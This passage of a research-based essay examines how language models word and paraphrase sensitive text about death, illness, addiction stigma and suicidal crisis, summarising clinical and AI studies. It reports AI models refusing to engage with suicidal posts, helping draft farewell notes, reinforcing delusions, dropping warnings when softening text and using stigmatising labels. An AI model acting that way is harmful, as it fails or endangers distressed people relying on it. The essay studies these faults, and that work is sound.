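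Hare asked whether such tools were any good and whether they could do the same kind of harm as the Hunter article. Blandness is harder for a tired family to notice than a word as bad as "useless". In an invented example, a daughter might give a model the note "He drove the school bus for thirty years and always waited for the late kids." The model might write that he was "a dedicated transport professional with a passion for serving his community". That is polite and roughly true, but it would suit almost any bus driver and omits that he waited for the late kids.

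### When recipients learn that a model wrote the words

In February 2023, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students about the fatal shooting at Michigan State University. The email ended with a note labelling the text a paraphrase from ChatGPT. Students objected and the office apologised. Because readers could see where the words came from, the complaints don't show that students would have objected to the wording alone.

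Experiments can separate the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of believing that an AI wrote it. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite two reviews of studies comparing supportive or medical replies by AI and by people. In one, all 19 results favoured the AI, and in the other, 13 of 15 studies did. They also cite experiments in which people found a reply less empathic if they believed an AI had written it, regardless of who wrote it. Kumar and colleagues likewise write that people feel less heard once they learn that an empathic message came from an AI.

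Those studies mostly concern replies to people seeking support, whereas a condolence comes from someone the reader knows. The reader may care more about whether her friend took any trouble than about whether a machine can feel sympathy. But a friend who used a model may still have chosen to write, corrected the draft and meant every word. The experiments suggest that disclosing the model's use would make the message less comforting, but they can't show by how much.

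In *When Is Emotion “Real”?*, the sociologist Radu argues that people accept printed sympathy cards, even though strangers wrote the words, because readers assume a person wrote the card and because sending one has a widely understood meaning, roughly "I care." A message from a model has no such settled meaning yet and may look like a shortcut. Radu thinks this could change, as it did for greeting cards, and points out that a model may help somebody who would otherwise say nothing.

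Radu offers an argument but no data. The comparison with cards also overlooks that everyone can see a card company wrote the verse, while a model's words look like the sender's own. A friend who later learns that a model wrote them may feel deceived as well as neglected. Many people already avoid this problem with cards by choosing a blank one or adding a memory in their own handwriting, and someone using a model could do the same.

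A model can also help people without writing their messages. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, some participants received feedback from an AI coach after each conversation. By the researchers' measure, 21.6% of them became reliably better at expressing empathy, compared with 2.9% of those who had no coaching. They gave less unwanted advice and dismissed feelings less often, and their messages did not become more alike. A language model did most of the scoring and played the people in trouble, but independent human raters also tended to prefer the higher-scoring conversations.

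## Medicine: naming death, illness and patients

A doctor who tells parents that their baby "may not make it" is trying to be gentle, but the parents may not realise that the baby could die. Gentleness and clarity conflict more here than in a condolence, whose reader already knows about the death. The parents may be hearing of the danger for the first time and may have to decide about treatment the same day. The same conflict arises when someone asks a language model to simplify a hospital letter or soften bad news. Most of the evidence concerns how clinicians talk and how models answer health questions, though a few studies had models rewrite such text.

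### Euphemisms in family meetings

For *Characterizing the Language Used to Discuss Death in Family Meetings* (2022), Barlet, Barks and colleagues recorded 68 meetings between clinicians and the parents of critically ill infants at one American hospital. Death came up in 33 of the meetings, which were about 13 infants. Of the 406 sentences that referred to death, 374 (92%) used what the researchers classed as a euphemism.

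| Type of wording | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| The word itself | "I think she would die" | 32 |
| Medical jargon | "If he were to code" | 144 |
| Colloquialism | "she would probably pass away" | 106 |
| Pronoun or vague noun | "when it would happen" | 88 |
| Survival framing | "a shorter life span" | 76 |

The numbers add up to more than 406 because some sentences contained more than one type. Clinicians most often used jargon, in 43% of their references to death, while families most often used colloquialisms. Families used "die" or a related word in 15% of their references, and clinicians in 5%.

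Jargon is an unusual euphemism because it isn't gentle. To "code" means that a patient's heart or breathing stops, and a parent who doesn't know the term will miss the danger. Some of the sentences classed as jargon used fairly ordinary words. For example, one clinician said that a fall in a baby's heart rate "could be an irrecoverable drop", which describes how the baby might die without mentioning death.

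Parents sometimes had to ask doctors to say the word "die". After a 350-word account of her baby's slow heart rate, one mother told the doctor, "I want you to say it." The doctor then said that the baby's heart rate might go all the way down and not come back up, "and she'll die". But the direct word could also hurt. One father recalled "a pretty rude lady" who walked in after the birth and said that the baby would probably die. It is unclear whether he objected to the word, the timing or her manner.

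The 92% figure overstates how unclear the clinicians and families were, because it includes phrases such as "they don't survive", which hardly anyone would misunderstand. Even without the 76 sentences that used survival framing, at least 298 of the 406 (73%) used some other euphemism. Many of those used "pass away", which is also clear to most adults.

The researchers also counted references to near-death events, such as a cardiac arrest that a baby had survived. A model that replaced every "code" with "die" would make some sentences clearer but would wrongly report a death in cases like this one.

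### Why training asks for "died"

Barlet and colleagues cite guidelines against clinicians using euphemisms, and studies in which patients and families said they preferred direct language. The main practical reason for being direct is that families often make decisions during these meetings or soon afterwards. Parents who don't understand that their child may die can't properly weigh whether to continue treatment.

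The name of an illness can also affect a decision. Barlet and colleagues describe research in which women were more likely to want surgery when they read about a "noninvasive cancer" than when they read about "a breast lesion" or "abnormal cells", although all three phrases described the same condition. A model could therefore change a patient's choice by rewording a diagnosis, even if it avoided blunders as obvious as "bosom peril". The research doesn't show which wording is best, since the word "cancer" may frighten some women into an operation they don't need.

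In the late 1990s, many clinicians felt pressure to withhold information in case it took away hope, according to *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES* (McCollom and Tsang, 2026). Many now learn to break bad news with SPIKES, a six-step method that Baile and colleagues introduced in 2000. They first prepare the setting, find out what the family already understands and ask how much detail they want. They then give the news, respond to the family's emotions and discuss what happens next.

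In this method, much of the gentleness comes from what surrounds the word "died", so a clinician can say it and still be kind. A paraphrase could lose that gentleness by cutting the words that prepare the family. It could also keep those words but replace "died" with "is no longer with us", which might leave the family unsure whether the patient has died.

Avoiding euphemisms doesn't guarantee clarity. *Cultures of Practice* (Morales, Schultz and colleagues, 2021) studied 88 physicians who each treated a simulated patient dying of cancer. Of the internal medicine physicians, 78% referred to death obliquely at least once, compared with 32% of the emergency physicians. Direct references to death didn't differ significantly between the specialties, so the emergency physicians were probably not blunter but talked about death less. Similarly, a check that only counted euphemisms would give a perfect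 score to a paraphrase that left out the death.

Not all advice favours direct wording. *Healthcare Professionals Describe Difficulties Encountered When Breaking Bad News to Oncology Patients* (2025), an Italian study, recommends "non-traumatizing terminology" and says that clinicians should not avoid hopeful elements. It also lists overly technical language as a barrier, consistent with Barlet and colleagues' view of jargon. Whether "died" is itself traumatising may depend on where the family lives.

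### When the direct word seems cold

Zhao, Hu and colleagues interviewed 10 physicians and 14 nurses at two hospitals in Yangzhou for *Culturally Informed Communication of Neonatal Death in Chinese Neonatal Intensive Care Units* (2026). The clinicians generally avoided the word "death" when talking to parents, and one called using it "too cold-blooded". Instead, they said that a child was "not going to make it" or "had found relief". One mentioned the slang expression "gua le" as a wittier way to tell younger parents, though an outsider might find it much colder than "died".

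The staff usually gave the news in stages. They first told the family that the baby was critically ill, then that the chances of survival were slim, and finally that the baby was not going to make it. By then the family had heard enough to understand the euphemism. If a model paraphrased only the last message, its reader would not have the earlier warnings and might take "not going to make it" less seriously.

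Some staff explained the illness with comparisons. One likened a baby's lungs to a torn balloon that nobody could blow up, then said the baby would die without the ventilator. So staff did not always avoid the word "die", and a comparison could lead up to it as well as replace it.

The researchers interviewed staff but no parents. Their study is good evidence that clinicians can avoid the word out of care, but it can't show that parents understood the substitutes or found them kinder. Staff usually told the father first, often because the family had asked them to, and many thought the mother too fragile to hear the news from them. Some mothers might have preferred to hear it directly.

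The preferences that Barlet and colleagues cite don't settle what these families would want. A model writing for them needs to base its choice to use or avoid "died" on who will read the message and what those readers have already heard, not on a fixed rule.

### Simplifying and softening clinical text

Suppose a baby's notes say, "Recurrent bradycardic events. Future events may be irrecoverable." Bradycardia is an abnormally slow heart rate. The table shows three invented rewrites of this note for her parents.

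| Request | Possible rewrite | What the parents learn |
|---|---|---|
| Simplify this | Her heart sometimes slows down a lot. One day it may not speed up again. | What may happen to her heart, but not that she may die |
| Soften this | Her heart has been a little slow at times, and we are watching her closely. | That she needs watching |
| Explain this gently, and say plainly what could happen | We are sorry to tell you this. Her heart sometimes slows down a lot. One day it may not speed up again, and she would die. | That she may die, and how |

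The first rewrite uses short, common words, so it would score well on a readability formula, but it has the same gap as "an irrecoverable drop". The second is misleading. The third is the clearest, but it states something the notes only imply. A clinician should confirm that interpretation before the parents see it, and somebody should probably be with them when they read it.

Researchers who test simplified records mostly look at accuracy and ease of understanding. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* (2025), 12 medical experts rated summaries that a model had simplified for heart patients. When the model rewrote a whole summary at once, the experts agreed in 85% of ratings that the result was correct and in 78% that it was complete. The figure for completeness rose to 92% when the model worked section by section, but the difference was not quite statistically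 significant. The experts also rated harmlessness and comprehensibility, but not tone.

In *Improving Patient Communication by Simplifying AI-Generated Dental Radiology Reports With ChatGPT* (2025), a hundred patients compared dental X-ray reports with two simplified versions and found the simplified ones more respectful and more considerate of their situation. This suggests that plain language need not sound cold. However, the original reports were also AI-generated, and few people dread a dental X-ray as they would a cancer scan. The empathy question also measured only whether the report took account of the patient's level of understanding, so a report could score well without acknowledging fear.

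*Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* (2025) reports a trial in which emergency eye patients compared discharge texts by GPT and by clinicians without knowing which was which. A patient may find a model's explanation easier to follow and still want a person to show concern.

Models vary widely in tone when they write directly to patients. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (2026) compared replies from three models to people with an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that could burst. Some were afraid of treatment and others of a rupture. GPT-5.4 wrote about 98 words per reply and showed almost no empathy to either group. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 240 words and nearly always included a disclaimer.

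Gemini 3 Pro changed the most. It opened with empathy in 40% of replies to people who feared treatment and 85% of replies to people who feared a rupture. The share that opened with the recommendation fell from 30% to 4.5%. A frightened person may welcome a kind opening, but it delays the answer.

Claude, by contrast, opened fewer replies with empathy when the person feared a rupture (28%, compared with 48%). But it more often acknowledged the person's feelings later in the reply, so judging its tone by the first sentence would be misleading. These replies were answers to questions, and a paraphrase has less freedom to add or move such sentences.

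### Labels for patients

The words used for a patient can do harm even when the medical facts are clear. Person-first language names the person before the condition, as in "a person with alcohol use disorder" instead of "an alcoholic". Researchers at Mass General Brigham tested how often models use the older labels and published the study in *The Journal of Addiction Medicine* as *Stigmatizing Language in Large Language Models for Alcohol and Substance Use Disorders*. The health system describes the test in *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language* (2025).

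Researchers gave 14 models 60 questions about alcohol use disorder, alcohol-associated liver disease and substance use disorder. Physicians checked the answers against language guides from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse and the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism. The institutes' names still contain words that the guides discourage. Some of the recommended changes are listed below.

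| Label | Objection | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Addict | Defines the person by the condition | Person with substance use disorder |
| Addicted baby | Blames the infant | Newborn with neonatal withdrawal syndrome |
| Habit | Makes a disorder sound trivial | Alcohol use disorder, unhealthy use |
| Clean or dirty | Implies moral purity or its absence | Testing negative or positive |

Stigmatising language appeared in 35.4% of the answers, but only 6.3% with revised prompts. If each model answered each question once, the number fell from about 297 of 840 answers to 53.

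Mass General Brigham reported this as an 88% reduction in the "likelihood" of stigmatising language, but the rate fell by 82%:

$$1 - \frac{6.3}{35.4} \approx 0.82$$

The 88% fits a fall in the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

$$\frac{0.354}{1 - 0.354} \approx 0.548 \qquad \frac{0.063}{1 - 0.063} \approx 0.067 \qquad 1 - \frac{0.067}{0.548} \approx 0.88$$

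Medical researchers often report odds because common statistical models produce them. Both figures describe a large improvement, but 82% is less misleading because most readers will take "likelihood" to mean the rate.

*Unmasking AI Bias* (Walter, 2025), an article for a commercial website about addiction, gives more detail. Two physicians scored each answer and a third settled disagreements. The revised prompts listed words to avoid and words to prefer, much like the guides the physicians used. The improvement therefore shows mainly that models can follow a word list, and doesn't show that patients would feel respected. The models were also from September 2024.

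Questions about liver disease were more than twice as likely to produce stigmatising language as questions about alcohol use disorder. This may be because models learn from medical writing that still uses phrases like "alcoholic cirrhosis". *Stigmatizing Language for Alcohol Use Disorder and Liver Disease* (2024) found terms such as "alcoholic" and "alcohol abuse" on 72 of the 82 American liver transplant websites that described these conditions.

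### Respectful answers about sexual health

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, tested newer models with a broader standard than a word list. They put 30 questions about sexually transmitted infections to GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, twice each. Two specialist physicians, who did not know which model wrote each answer, scored the 180 answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including destigmatisation, meaning non-judgmental, person-first and culturally sensitive language.

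DeepSeek had a median of 4.5 for destigmatisation, while Kimi and GPT-5.4 both had 4.0, but Kimi's answers tended to score higher than GPT-5.4's. In the statistical model, the two Chinese models scored 0.38 and 0.32 points higher than GPT-5.4. These differences are modest, and the answers were mostly respectful. The two physicians agreed closely (weighted kappa 0.89), but no patients took part, and people with an infection might notice judgments that the physicians missed.

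Longer answers tended to score better for destigmatisation, with a correlation of 0.41, but in the Mass General Brigham study they were more likely to contain stigmatising language. The studies measured different things, and a longer answer has more room both for a stigmatising word and for an explanation that an infection is common and nobody's fault. A model that shortens such an answer could remove that reassurance without adding any stigmatising words.

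The physicians rated GPT-5.4's answers as more understandable than DeepSeek's, even though standard readability formulas estimated that GPT-5.4's required about 16 years of schooling and DeepSeek's about 12. Neither the ratings nor the formulas can replace asking patients what they understood, because physicians may not be good judges of what a patient can follow and the formulas only measure things like the length of words and sentences.

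### Labels already in the text

The closest evidence on paraphrase concerns whether models repeat the user's own words. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* (de Vries and Schaub, 2026) reports that the models in the Mass General Brigham study used "addict" and "alcoholic" particularly often when those words appeared in the user's text, but it doesn't say how much more often. It also cites work by Hackl, which found that models often used person-first language for depression and anxiety but did so far less reliably for addiction, sometimes introducing a label the user had not used.

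A model that paraphrases medical notes will often encounter these labels. CHCS, an American health policy organisation, describes a study of more than 500,000 notes about patients with substance use disorder. Of those patients, 61% had at least one note with a term such as "alcoholic" or "user". A program could flag the most obvious labels before a model copies them into a letter the patient will read.

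Copying a label may be right when the patient chose it. Sundaram, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *There's a lot of people who love them*, interviewed 11 people who used drugs and 23 clinicians at a Boston hospital. One patient disliked being called an addict but said, "when I call myself an addict, it's fine." Another refused to say the word even at Narcotics Anonymous meetings, where members usually use it, and preferred to say he was in recovery. A third didn't care which word people used.

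Suppose a man asks a model to tidy up a letter that begins "I'm an addict and I need help." Changing this to "I am a person with a substance use disorder" would follow the guides but remove his own description of himself. If he asks the model to explain his test results, however, it should not reply "As an addict, you ...". Matching a person's wording is usually a good rule when the subject is a death, but a word that someone applies to himself can be an insult from someone else.

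Some of the clinicians thought person-first language was too long for busy colleagues, or a matter of semantics. The patients mostly wanted respect and plain language, including the use of their own names. "Mr Lewis has asked for help with his drinking" may be plainer and more respectful than "the individual with alcohol use disorder", which puts the person first but sounds bureaucratic.

### Rewriting stigmatising text

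Ordinary verbs can also be stigmatising. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models invented notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia (a condition that causes widespread pain). They made stigmatising versions of each note by adding wording that cast doubt on, blamed or maligned the patient.

| Attitude | Stigmatising version | Neutral version |
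|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | "still has 10/10 pain" |
| Blame | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" |
| Maligning | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" | After his own research, "he believes he may have fibromyalgia" |

All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment after reading the stigmatising versions, and one stigmatising sentence was enough to shift their decisions. Language expressing doubt had the largest effect on treatment. A paraphrase that changed "says" to "insists" might therefore affect a patient's care as well as his feelings, at least if another model read it later.

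Huang and colleagues then told models to paraphrase the notes neutrally before making a decision. The prompt defined the three attitudes and told the models to keep all the clinical information. They tried this on four models, choosing the one most affected for each condition. Paraphrasing worked less well than letting the model reason for longer about the original note. They conclude that models struggle to identify stigmatising language even though it influences them.

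Some of the bias that remained after paraphrasing may have come from clinical facts that the model was right to keep. The researchers say that only the subjective framing changed, but in the second pair of notes "frequently" became "sometimes", and the neutral version doesn't mention that the patient runs out early. A doctor could reasonably treat those two patients differently, and a model that kept all the clinical information could not have produced the neutral version. The first pair is a better test of tone, though even there the neutral version states the pain as fact, while the other only reports what the patient says.

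In *Words Matter*, Bouzoubaa, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2024) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 to remove stigma from Reddit posts about people who use drugs, using three kinds of instruction. The first was a bare request. The second explained what makes wording stigmatising, and the third also described the post's emotion and style and asked the model to keep them. Five reviewers compared the results for 110 posts. The table shows how often they ranked each of GPT-4's versions first among the six from both models.

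| Instruction to GPT-4 | Least stigmatising | Most faithful | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| With explanation | 7 | 33 | 24 |
| With explanation and style | 18 | 49 | 37 |

The bare request removed the most stigma but often lost the writer's meaning. One post called decriminalising drugs "a dangerous and dumb idea". GPT-4 changed this to "a complex and controversial topic that merits a thoughtful discussion", which removes both the insult and the opinion. A patient's angry letter of complaint could similarly become a request for dialogue.

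Even the most faithful method could soften a text too much. Bouzoubaa and colleagues present one of its rewrites as a success because it removed the stereotypes and kept the tone. The original post said of people who start taking drugs that "you usually end up dead". The rewrite changed this to "the outcomes are often heartbreaking", which doesn't mention death.

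## Crisis: restating what a person in danger has said

Softening a message from someone who wants to die can hide the danger she is in. Counsellors face this risk when they use restatement, which means saying back in their own words what a person has told them. Restatement shows that they were listening and lets the person correct them. A language model does something similar when it summarises a desperate message for a relative, or begins its reply by repeating what the person said. Most studies of how models respond to people in crisis assess whether the reply was safe, so the evidence about wording is mostly indirect.

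### How counsellors use restatement

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EMPATH*, studied 2,478 Crisis Text Line conversations between volunteers and grieving Black Americans and African Americans. They automatically classified the volunteers' messages into eight strategies. Restatement made up 6.3% of them, and reflection of feelings, which names the emotion instead of repeating the content, made up 5.0%. Reassurance (37.4%) and questions (24.3%) were far more common.

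They also estimated how distress changed after each strategy. A small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, gave every message one of 37 emotion labels, and a lexicon supplied a score $v$ for how pleasant that emotion is, from 0 to 1. The distress score and its change are:

$$d = 1 - v \qquad \Delta d = d(u_{t+1}) - d(u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the person's message before the volunteer writes, and $u_{t+1}$ is the person's next message. To use invented figures, if "hopeless" had a pleasantness of 0.1 and "sadness" had 0.2, a move from "hopeless" to "sadness" would lower distress from 0.9 to 0.8.

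On average, distress fell after reassurance and suggestions but rose slightly after restatements and questions. Gong and colleagues don't conclude that restatement fails, because restating often encourages people to say more before they start to feel better. Volunteers may also restate most when someone has just begun to describe something painful, in which case distress might have risen anyway.

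The distress score is too coarse to compare one restatement with another. If the model labels both "I'm sick of everything" and "I want to die" as hopeless, they get the same score. The labels can also be wrong. One person wrote that they felt alone, had to hide it from the children, and had a son who was about the only one who understood. The model labelled this "hopeful" because of the son. A restatement based on that label might read "It's good that your son is there for you", which would leave out the loneliness.

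That message was in African American Language, a variety of English that the researchers warn such models often misread. The researchers paraphrased the message for publication to protect the person's privacy, while keeping the features of the dialect.

### Four restatements of one message

Suppose a woman writes, "I'm so tired. Everyone would be better off without me, and I don't want to wake up tomorrow." The table shows four invented restatements and their likely effects, though nobody has tested these particular sentences.

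| Restatement | Wording | Likely effect on her | What someone who reads only this would think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understates | You're worn out and feeling a bit down. | She may feel that nobody heard the rest, and stop | She needs some sleep |
| Overstates | You've decided to end your life tonight. | She may take fright and withdraw what she said | She has a plan and needs emergency help at once |
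| Turns it clinical | You're experiencing passive suicidal ideation. | She may feel like a case | A clinician would understand it, but her sister might take "passive" to mean mild |
| Matches | You're exhausted, it feels as if everyone would be better off without you, and you don't want to wake up tomorrow. | She can see that the message got through, and can correct it | She may be suicidal, and somebody needs to ask her |

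The understated version resembles the minimising replies to grief, but it does more damage in a summary than in a conversation, where the woman can object that she meant something worse. A counsellor who takes over the next shift and reads only "worn out and feeling a bit down" has no reason to ask her whether she did.

An understated summary also makes an obvious warning sign subtle. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests of six major models by the company Mpathic. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide, but they struggled when signs of risk were subtle or emerged over a long conversation. A second model that received the softened summary might therefore miss a sign it would have noticed in the original.

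Overstating can cause a false alarm, as Apple's summary of the hike could have done. The less obvious fault in the clinical version is the term "passive suicidal ideation," which usually means wishing to be dead without intending to act on it. The woman hasn't said whether she intends to act, and nobody has asked her, so the term could reassure a clinician without grounds.

Even the matching version has to add "It feels as if" to her words, to make clear that the belief is hers. Claude comforted the bereaved father by repeating his words with only the pronouns changed, but the same method here would produce "Everyone would be better off without you", which would sound like agreement. A paraphraser that cut "It feels as if" to save space would present her belief as the counsellor's opinion.

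Her last sentence could still mean either that she is exhausted or that she wants to die. A restatement can't settle which, so the counsellor has to ask. Research that Judd and colleagues cite in their evaluation of a language model, described below, found that asking about suicide in clinical settings doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. The wording of the question still matters. In *Acceptability and content validity of suicidality screening items*, pregnant women and new mothers all thought health professionals should ask, but many were uncomfortable with questions that used words such as "dead" or "kill".

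### Words for suicide

According to *Online media reporting of suicidal behaviour in Ghana*, the World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention advise against "committed suicide" because it suggests a crime and a sin and reinforces stigma. They suggest "took her own life" or "ended his life". Other campaigns recommend "died by suicide". People object to "committed" because it is used in phrases like "commit murder", and suicide is no longer a crime in most countries.

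Describing a suicide as "successful" or an attempt as "failed" presents death as an achievement and survival as a bad outcome. *Words Left Unspoken* explains that charities such as Samaritans discourage "completed suicide" for a similar reason.

The best evidence on what people affected by suicide think of these terms is a 2018 online survey reported in *Language use and suicide* (Padmanathan, Biddle and colleagues, 2019). Respondents had considered or attempted suicide, or knew somebody who had considered, attempted or died by it. They rated terms from 1 (not acceptable) to 5 (acceptable). The main analysis used complete responses from English-speaking countries, most of them from the UK, Australia and the US.

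| Wording | Median rating | Middle half of ratings | Arguments for or against |
|---|---|---|---|
| took their own life | 5 | 4 to 5 | Recognises the person's choice, but leaves out "suicide" |
| died by suicide | 5 | 3 to 5 | Names the cause, but may hide the person's choice |
| committed suicide | 2 to 4, depending on the group | 1 to 5 | Familiar and direct, but suggests a crime |
| successful suicide | 1 | 1 to 2 | Presents the death as an achievement |
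| attempted suicide | 4 | 3 to 5 | Clear and accurate |
| near miss | 1 | 1 to 2 | Makes light of the event, and may imply that surviving was a failure |

Opinion on "committed suicide" differed most among the 319 people who had been affected only through someone they knew outside work. Their median score was 3, but at least a quarter gave the phrase the lowest score and at least a quarter the highest. This group includes friends and relatives of people who survived, so the scores aren't for the bereaved alone.

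Some bereaved people preferred the discouraged phrase "committed suicide." One parent wrote that "committed" was exactly what their son had done, and added, "Don't you dare 'correct' me!" Another participant argued that people also commit to marriage, though "commit to" is a different construction. Someone who preferred "took their own life" for a friend wrote that it "keeps her human."

Asked for the single most appropriate term, 367 survey respondents chose "commit suicide" and 211 chose "took their own life". But those 367 gave "took their own life" a median rating of 5, so that phrase would probably offend fewer people as a default. None of the 33 respondents who had encountered suicide only through work or volunteering chose "commit suicide" as the best term. Professionals who write guidelines may therefore underestimate how many people with personal experience prefer it.

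The survey is limited because the researchers recruited through charities, social media and their own networks, and only 62% of responses were complete. It measured which terms people find acceptable, so it is good evidence that "successful suicide" is not a polite expression, but it doesn't show that "committed suicide" makes stigma worse or stops anyone from seeking help.

Nobody seems to have published a test of which of these terms language models use by default, or whether they copy "committed suicide" from a source. The phrase probably appears often in their training data because, according to the Ghanaian study, it is still common in news reports. Models also tend to repeat labels such as "addict" when a user writes them, so they may copy this phrase too.

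The wording a paraphraser should use depends partly on whose words they are. If a father asks for help with a letter that says his son "committed suicide", changing the phrase would correct him about his own son. If a newspaper asks for a summary of an inquest, "took his own life" is a safer choice. In either case, a paraphraser should not change "died suddenly" to "died by suicide". People bereaved by suicide often keep the cause secret to avoid blame and judgement, according to the review *Suicide-related stigma and its relationship with help-seeking, mental health, suicidality and grief*. In *Words Left Unspoken*, some relatives supporting a person after a suicide attempt avoided the word "suicide" altogether.

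### Replies that close the conversation

A kindly worded reply can still seem dismissive if it gives the person no reason to keep talking. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested this with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model from April 2025 that performs about as well as GPT-4o mini on academic tests. They recruited 43 mental health professionals and trainees in the US, most of whom had treated a suicidal client in the past year.

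The clinicians played five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, one per message, including hopelessness, a past suicide attempt and past self-injury without intent to die. The clinicians paraphrased a prepared statement for each message, then marked whether the model's reply named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the person to seek support, gave a specific resource such as a crisis line, or invited further discussion. They marked 829 replies.

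The model nearly always showed empathy and encouraged people to seek support. It gave a specific resource in 41% of replies and invited further discussion in only 14%. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When a client disclosed past self-injury in the seventh message, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 3.5%), about a sixth of the chance in the first message.

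A typical reply might be, "I'm so sorry you're going through this. Please reach out to a mental health professional or someone you trust." This is polite, but someone who has just disclosed the latest of seven painful things may think the model is ending the conversation. Judd and colleagues argue that people often turn to chatbots with things they can't tell those around them, so withdrawal could feel like the rejection they feared. Adding "What has today been like?" would show them that they can keep talking.

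The model also sometimes failed to acknowledge the risk to the person. It acknowledged this risk in an estimated 85% of first replies about past self-injury, but in only 27% of those about past suicidal thoughts. Someone who mentions having wanted to die and gets sympathy for "a hard time" may conclude that the model didn't notice or didn't take it seriously. But acknowledgement became more common as the conversation went on, so the replies didn't become colder in every way.

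It is less certain that the disclosures caused the fall in invitations. Every message added a risk factor, so the number of risk factors rose with the length of the conversation. The model might have invited less discussion in a long conversation about gardening too, but the study did not test this. The starting figure of 5% suggests that many people would never have received an invitation, so they might notice a general lack of interest more than a withdrawal. The clinicians judged the replies by professional standards, and no one in danger took part.

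Other models may behave differently, but Judd and colleagues cite an earlier study that found similarly inconsistent replies when several commercial models were given single messages about serious risks. A person who keeps talking to a chatbot may put off contacting someone who can come in person, so more conversation isn't always better. But a reply can both give a crisis line and ask how the person is feeling.

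Judd and colleagues used embeddings to compare the clinicians' paraphrases and found that versions of the same statement mostly clustered together, which suggests that they kept the topic. One paraphrase about hopelessness also mentioned losing a job and was closer to the messages about stressful events. Embedding similarity is poor at detecting tone, though, so the clustering doesn't show that every clinician conveyed the same degree of despair.

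### When safety and wording come apart

The largest study of crisis replies is more about safety than wording. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published it on August 31, 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations in which users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania talked to 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored the models on 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

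Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they helped people connect with human support more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This is a large improvement in safety, but it doesn't show that the newer models' replies are better worded.

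Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the person's situation as a task. Some models still helped with farewell notes or with stories that seemed to be about the user's own suicide. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reports that a single reply may both urge the user to seek support and supply what they asked for.

Suppose a man asks a model to make a letter to his children sound warmer, and the letter is plainly a goodbye. Even if the model keeps his voice and chooses every word well, rewriting the letter is the wrong thing to do, because he needs a response to the danger he is in. The rewrite would still score highly on any measure of tone alone.

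Warm wording can also do harm gradually. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes a test of nine models in which validation and reassurance sometimes reinforced the problem that made a simulated user vulnerable. The concerning behaviour often built up over several replies, so a rater who saw only one reply might find it supportive.

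Safe advice can also fit the person poorly. In a conversation that Gong and colleagues paraphrase, a volunteer referred someone who had lost a child to an online community for people in similar situations. In a conversation written entirely by a model, the volunteer listed the 988 crisis line and the emergency room. Both suggestions are sensible, but only the first reflects what the person had said.

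Language models often seem to miss what a person has told them. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models more than 3,200 social media posts from collections about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. GPT-5-nano checked the replies for 29 faults, including stigma, inaccurate information and inattention to the disclosure. On posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, it flagged at least one fault in 17.8% to 63.9% of replies, depending on the model. The main faults were inattention and refusal to engage.

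The researchers then tried telling the models what each post was about, for example that it expressed suicidal thoughts. The models engaged more often, but their replies were not reliably less risky. Instructions from clinicians consistently reduced both risk and refusals. The instructions covered how to acknowledge what the person had said, check whether she was safe and help her find support. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports a similar gap in other research, in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help.

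Goel and colleagues relied on a model judge, and their list of faults doesn't distinguish a badly worded acknowledgement from a missing one. The reply "I hear that you are experiencing suicidal ideation" might pass the check for inattention, although the exhausted woman would probably have preferred to hear her own words.

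## Whether preference training and other methods correct tone

Preference training can change a model's wording. For example, a developer who dislikes replies such as "I hear that you are experiencing suicidal ideation" could show people that sentence beside a plainer one, ask which is better, and train a model on their choices. But this moves the wording towards what the raters liked, and most raters are not bereaved, ill or in danger when they choose. The experiments below are indirect evidence about paraphrases of distressed people's writing, because they used scientific abstracts, answers to questions, requests for advice and unfinished sentences.

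### How raters' choices change a model's wording

In RLHF, the reward model learns to give a higher score to whichever of two answers raters prefer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the rewards of the two answers, and only the gap between them matters. A gap of 0 means raters choose each answer half the time, and a gap of 1 means they choose the higher-reward answer 73% of the time. Conversely, if raters choose answer $a$ with probability $p$, the gap $r_a - r_b$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

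The developers then tune the language model to write answers with high rewards. A model tuned for reward alone might end up repeating whatever the reward model overrates, so they also penalise it for moving away from its starting point. The aim is to maximise:

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

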